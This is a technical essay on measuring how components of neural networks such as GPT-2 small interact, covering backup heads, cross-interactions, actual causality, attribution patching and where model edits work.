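The gate network behaves more like AND and the backup network more like OR. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate AND with an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves the neuron without a clean "Peace". The head's interaction is therefore positive, while the neuron's is zero because the circuit's whole effect on the answer passes through it.

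The gate analogy does not fit the negative name movers. Their interaction is positive, like that of the induction heads, but an induction head helps only when the other heads have clean inputs, whereas head 10.7 harms the answer in both settings, though less in the clean one. A gate cannot represent a component that pushes towards the wrong answer. The analogy also allows only full dependence or full redundancy, so it does not fit the backup network, where B makes up for 70% of A.

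A third difficulty is that a head's interaction combines its relations to everything else into one number. The interaction is negative for the backup name movers that resemble name movers, but that alone doesn't show that they form an OR gate with the name movers. Testing this requires ablating the two groups together.

### Interactions among sets of components

For two components A and B, both noised in the clean run, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction by

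joint effect of A and B = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction is also the amount by which the effect of A changes once B is removed. In the backup network, removing A has an effect of 0.6, removing B has no effect and removing both has an effect of 2, so the cross-interaction is +1.4. In the gate network, the single effects are 4 and 2 and the joint effect is 4, so the cross-interaction is −2.

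These signs are opposite to those of A's own interactions, −1.4 and +2, because the two quantities subtract in opposite orders. A's own interaction is its effect with everything else clean minus its effect with everything else corrupted, while the cross-interaction is A's effect with B ablated minus its effect with B intact. Backups therefore have a positive cross-interaction, and components that depend on each other to help the answer have a negative one.

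For larger sets, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction for every pair, triple and larger group. Three components can interact even if no two of them do. For example, if any one of the three is enough for an output of 1, every single effect and pairwise interaction is 0, and the whole effect comes from the three-way interaction. Computing every interaction is impractical, since the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone form about 67 million groups of two or more.

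Fortunately, the same formula works for two sets taken as wholes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the IOI circuit with the 118 heads outside it:

| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This was true on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so it isn't an artefact of averaging. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52. The other heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but push towards the wrong name and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. A single number for their contribution, measured in either state, would therefore be misleading.

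The pairwise interactions support some of what Wang and colleagues inferred and complicate the rest. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross-interactions, the largest being −0.503 for heads 8.6 and 5.5. Each head is less useful without the other, as one would expect of successive steps in a procedure. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions. Without head 8.6, the harm done by 10.7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62, and the harm done by 11.10 falls from 0.83 to 0.41. The negative heads also depend on the S-inhibition heads, but because they are harmful, removing an S-inhibition head makes their effect less negative, which gives the interaction the same sign as for a backup head.

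If the backup heads stand in for the three name movers, removing the name movers should make each backup matter more. Surprisingly, the effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four backups that behave like name movers, each change by less than 0.02. The effect of head 10.2 does grow, from 0.05 to 0.31, and those of heads 10.6 and 11.9 grow by about 0.10 and 0.07. Head 11.2 switches from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Conditional co-ablation, which in effect sums a head's interactions with the removed set, measures this kind of growth.

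This result is compatible with the original finding because the two experiments measured different effects. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effect on the logits after the knockout, using a 2% threshold that they describe as arbitrary. The cross-interactions use total effects, which include the response of every later component. After the name movers are removed, a head could contribute more directly to the answer, yet removing it as well could have little total effect if other heads compensate. That would fit Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' combined direct contribution tripled after the same removal, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation for these three heads. For now, "backup" is a reasonable label for the group, though it may not fit some of its members.

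Cross-interactions can also correct an earlier description of a circuit. Michael Hanna and colleagues described the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small as a chain in the greater-than task, where each layer relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. A pure chain should give only negative cross-interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative values between MLP 0 and each of the next three layers, but positive values between MLP 2 and both MLP 1 (+0.216) and MLP 3 (+0.134). Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. The layers partly duplicate each other, so testing them one at a time understates their joint effect. Mean and resample ablation gave the same pattern.

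### Removing interaction or reporting it

Giving each component one score, so that the scores add up to the output, requires removing interaction. Using only denoising effects removes it from each head's score but misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Using a corrupted prompt closer to the clean one reduces interaction, but the induction heads no longer show up. Treating a group of heads as one unit hides the interactions inside the group but not those with the rest of the model, such as the −2.52 between the IOI circuit and the other heads. Freezing everything after the component also removes interaction, but the result then depends on the frozen values.

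Changing the output measure can also reduce interaction. Part of the synergy that Vig and colleagues found among neurons comes from measuring bias as a ratio of probabilities, and that part would disappear on the logit scale. But a better scale cannot remove the interaction between A and its backup B, because B actually responds to the loss of A.

A more drastic option is to penalize interaction during training. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) keeps a trained network fixed and adds a second network that computes the output from a set of named concepts. For an aircraft controller, the concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". One of the training penalties, called independence, is the squared difference between the change in output when all the concepts switch on together and the sum of the changes when each switches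 on alone. This pushes the concepts' joint effect towards the sum of their separate effects.

The penalty acts on the total of all the interactions among the concepts, so positive and negative interactions could cancel without each being zero. The explanation also applies to the added network, which learns to imitate the original, and the original may still combine the same concepts in ways that do not add. Rountree and colleagues allow for leftover interaction by splitting the total effect into a direct effect, one indirect effect per concept, and a residual interaction term, following earlier work on several mediators.

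Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead argue for reporting interaction as a result in its own right, following the epidemiologists Ikram and VanderWeele. They accept that a truly modular description of a component would require controlling for interaction, but the only methods guaranteed to do so search through combinations of components, which is infeasible for current models. A large interaction indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt, and that a search that adds one component at a time may miss part of the mechanism. Measuring interaction for single components also takes little compute. In GPT-2 small, it takes one clean run, one corrupted run, and two patched runs for each of the 144 heads, or 290 runs in total per pair of prompts. Testing every pair of heads would take another 10,296 runs.

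They caution against reading too much into the numbers. Wang and colleagues had sorted the IOI heads into distinct groups by other means, and the signs of the interactions agree with those groups. In a model where many components share a function, an interaction would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. A head's own interaction also does not replace the search through combinations, since it did not reveal which backups respond to the name movers.

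The choice between the two depends mostly on whether the researcher can change the model. An engineer building a controller that someone has to certify can reasonably accept the drawbacks of a model whose contributions add up, and can check how much interaction remains. A researcher explaining an existing model cannot change it. If half of a network's output exists only when two components work together, as in the gate network, any method that assigns all of the output to single components has to divide that half by convention, and the resulting split would look like a finding about the components.

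## What one effect cannot tell about a component's role

Two components can have the same total effect, or the same direct effect, and still do different jobs. Compare A in the backup network with two components that have no backup: P, which writes 0.6 to the output, and Q, which writes 2.

| Component, on the clean input | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| A, with B as its backup | 2.0 | 0.6 |
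| P, without a backup | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Q, without a backup | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Ablation gives A and P the same score, while direct logit attribution gives A and Q the same score. An engineer pruning the network can treat A like P, because removing either causes a drop of 0.6, but someone tracing where the answer came from should treat A like Q.

Reporting both effects distinguishes these three components from one another, but it does not distinguish A from a component that a later one always opposes. Only the later component's contribution in the ordinary run distinguishes those two cases, as with the two versions of B compared earlier.

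B is harder to identify than A, because in the intact network it looks exactly like a component N that always adds 0 to the output. B and N differ only once A is removed. The dormant backups in GPT-2 small are a milder case. Gong and colleagues report that ablating the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

### When either of two parts is enough

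*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have broken it, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. In both cases the bottle still breaks if either throw is removed, so a test that removes one throw at a time identifies neither as a cause.

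Overdetermination occurs, for example, when A₁ = u, A₂ = u and output = 2 × max(A₁, A₂). Preemption occurs in the backup network if the backup is complete, so that B = max(0, 2u − A). N is the component that always outputs 0.

| Component | Total effect, clean run | Direct effect, clean run | Denoising effect | Effect once the other part is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ or A₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
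| A, with a complete backup | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, the complete backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mueller classifies the backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and writes that simple ablation would find the first part and miss the backup. This is true of the original backup network, where A still has a total effect of 0.6. If the backup is complete, ablation finds neither part, and the researcher must measure A's direct effect to find A.

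Overdetermination can arise when a later component saturates. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a third that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, either one alone might activate the third neuron almost fully, so removing one would change little. As of 2024, according to Mueller, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel contributions usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect.

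Mueller recommends testing components in both directions, by ablating them when they are active and injecting high activations when they are not. Denoising, one form of injection, finds A₁, A₂ and A in the table but misses B, whose clean value is 0. Forcing either B or N to 2 on the corrupted input would raise the output to 2, so this test shows only what a component could write if something activated it. Telling B and N apart requires removing A first. Because testing every combination of components in a large model is infeasible, Mueller suggests a greedy search, like the one Vig and colleagues used to select heads.

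A second difficulty is that A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had rolled. Similarly, a component can strongly influence a later component that affects the answer and still have almost no effect on the answer.

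Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had traced this behaviour to a feature in layer 3, but its circuit included nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search, using the feature's activation as the output measure instead of the logit difference. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. It also contained features for citations with numbers in brackets, which may reflect the test data more than the way the model counts. Measuring effects on intermediate components finds steps that are missed when only the effect on the answer is measured, but it also produces a longer list of features that someone has to sort through.

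### Which component is responsible?

When an attention layer is ablated and later layers compensate, McGrath and colleagues ask which of them is responsible for the output. They suggest looking for an answer in the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of one particular event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives three conditions for the fact that X has the value x to be a cause of an outcome:

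1. X has the value x, and the outcome occurs.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if X had had some other value while some set of other variables, possibly empty, kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. This matters when X stands for several variables.

The second condition lets the researcher freeze any variables while replacing a component. The component is a cause if replacing it changes the outcome for at least one choice of frozen variables.

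The definition needs a yes-or-no outcome, so let the outcome be that the backup network's output is at least 1. On the clean input, removing A leaves an output of 1.4, which still meets the threshold. But removing A with B frozen at its actual value of 0 leaves 0, so A is a cause. B is not a cause if it can take only the values its equation allows, because none of them would lower the output. Once A has been removed, the whole output of 1.4 comes from B, so B is the cause in that run. The answer to McGrath and colleagues' question therefore depends on the run, with A responsible in the intact network and B in the ablated one.

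Under Halpern's definition, A₁ and A₂ together are a cause of the overdetermined network's output, but neither is a cause alone. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) defines a related measure, the degree of responsibility, as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on the component. Once A₁ or A₂ is removed, the output depends on the other, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. If any one of ten heads were enough to produce the output, each would have a degree of 1/10.

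These verdicts depend on the threshold the researcher sets for the outcome. In Halpern's example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only the first is. If it takes 50, neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are. Similarly, if two heads add 1.0 and 0.6 to a logit difference, the verdicts on them would change with the threshold even though their effects stayed the same.

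Whether an event counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose that lightning and a dropped match both strike a dry forest, and either would start the fire. If the model includes only these two events and the fire, neither event is a cause by itself. If we add a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning", the lightning becomes a cause and the match does not. Halpern considers this a strength, because adding the variable expresses an interest in how the fire started. Interpretability researchers make a similar choice when they take heads, layers or neurons as the components, and this choice could change which parts count as responsible.

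Erasure creates a different problem. In a toy network from McGrath and colleagues, a component x copies the input u and a later component f = −x cancels it, so the output is always 0. When u is 1, setting x to 0 while freezing f at −1 changes the output to −1, so the definition counts x as a cause of the output being 0. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which an assassin poisons a drink only because a bodyguard has already added the antidote. The definition makes the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, which seems wrong. Halpern therefore excludes abnormal situations, such as the assassin adding poison when there is no antidote. In the network, this would mean excluding the state where x is 0 and f is still −1. But A counted as a cause because B was frozen at 0 after A was removed, and no input produces that state either. Excluding one state and accepting the other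 would need a justification.

Even with those choices settled, the search takes a lot of computation. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, speed up the search by calculating bounds on a network's output for whole groups of frozen sets at once. They look for causes among input features connected in a causal graph, not among the network's components. Their method found all the minimal causes for graphs of up to 28 variables within 180 seconds per case. Each variable can belong to the cause, stay frozen or respond, which gives 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small would give about 5 × 10⁶⁸. In 68.7% of the paper's cases there was more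 than one minimal cause, so even an exact search often doesn't identify a single cause.

### Effects that cancel

A component can have large effects of opposite sign that nearly cancel in its total effect. This is a particular problem when researchers estimate effects instead of measuring them, as they must in large models. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations, and each would need its own patched run. Attribution patching avoids those runs by applying the slope estimate used in edge attribution patching to whole components.

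Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching misses important components when their direct and indirect effects almost cancel. For example, a component with a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.9 has a total effect of 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large in magnitude, at −1.995, the estimated total is 0.005, which is 20 times too small.

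Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer and blocks the slope through that layer, which is equivalent to freezing the layer's output at its clean value. With L layers, the new estimate is

GradDrop estimate = (sum of the sizes of the L estimates) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives 0. Suppose a model has four layers, the component is in layer 1, and the whole opposing response comes from layer 3. Blocking layers 1 to 4 in turn gives estimates of 0, 0.005, 2.0 and 0.005, which sum to 2.01, and dividing by 3 gives 0.67. This overstates the true total of 0.1, but it moves the component up the list of candidates. Kramár and colleagues then run actual patching on the top candidates, which would give 0.1 for this component.

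GradDrop therefore prevents a bad estimate from hiding a component, but the final number is still a total effect, which does not show the separate 2.0 and −1.9. To see whether cancellation had caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect. For the three missed components that GradDrop helped most, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. A's ratio in the backup network is 3.3. The component with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, the cancellation must have been between two indirect routes.

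Kramár and colleagues also take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging, so that opposite effects on different prompts do not cancel. This discards the direction of the effect.

### Where an effect is largest and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues edited the layers that causal tracing marked as important for recalling a fact in order to change that fact. Researchers have also treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit alone does not establish that edits succeed in proportion to the measured effect, that editing this component is necessary, or that it is the best place to edit. Mueller summarizes the paper as finding that causal localization fails to identify the best places to update parameters, and suggests that this may be partly because it misses redundant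 causes.

Redundancy produces such a mismatch in the backup network. Suppose an editor wants the output to be 0 on the clean input. A has the largest effect on every measure, so she changes its equation to A = 0, but B responds and the output is 1.4. B had no effect on any measure in the intact run, but if she leaves A alone and changes B's equation to B = −2u, the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

Redundancy is only one possible reason. An effect describes what a component does with its current weights, but the result of an edit depends on what the component would do with different ones. The 2023 result is evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit, but it does not settle whether tracing correctly describes how the unedited model recalls the fact.

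### Matching the question to the effect

Each effect measures one aspect of a component's role, and further runs can measure much of the rest. The run counts below are for one pair of prompts.

| Question | Effect to measure | What it leaves out | Extra runs that recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the component write into the answer now? | Natural direct effect, from one ordinary run for all components | What later components do with its output, and how they respond to its loss | One run per component, with the component replaced and everything later recomputed |
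| What would removing it do? | Total effect, from the clean run and one patched run per component | How much of the answer the component wrote, and how much other components made up | None, if the researcher saved every later component's output in both runs |
| Which later parts use it? | Path-specific effects, from two runs per set of receivers after the clean and corrupted runs | Routes that nobody tested, and how the tested routes combine | Two runs for each new set of receivers, and two with all the receivers patched together |
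| Does its contribution depend on the others? | Interaction, meaning the noising effect minus the denoising effect, from two patched runs per component | Which other components it depends on | One run with a suspected set ablated, then one per component with that set and the component ablated |

There is little reason to report a total effect by itself, because the two runs used to compute it also give the direct effect and each later component's response. The exception is a component at an earlier position in the prompt, such as an induction head in the IOI task. It has no direct effect on the answer, so only path-specific effects show how its output reaches the answer.

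Only the last row can distinguish B from N, and only if the researcher suspects A. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a component's effect after removing a set equals the sum of all its interactions with members of that set, including interactions among three or more components. If the set is the three name movers, each candidate head has seven such interactions, and two ablation runs per head measure their sum. The runs don't measure the individual interactions, and positive and negative ones can cancel.

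Searching for backup heads becomes impractical without some idea of which heads to ablate. If a backup contributes only when three particular heads have all been ablated, detecting it requires ablating all four together. GPT-2 small has about 17.2 million groups of four heads. Wang and colleagues avoided such a search because they already knew which three heads to remove.
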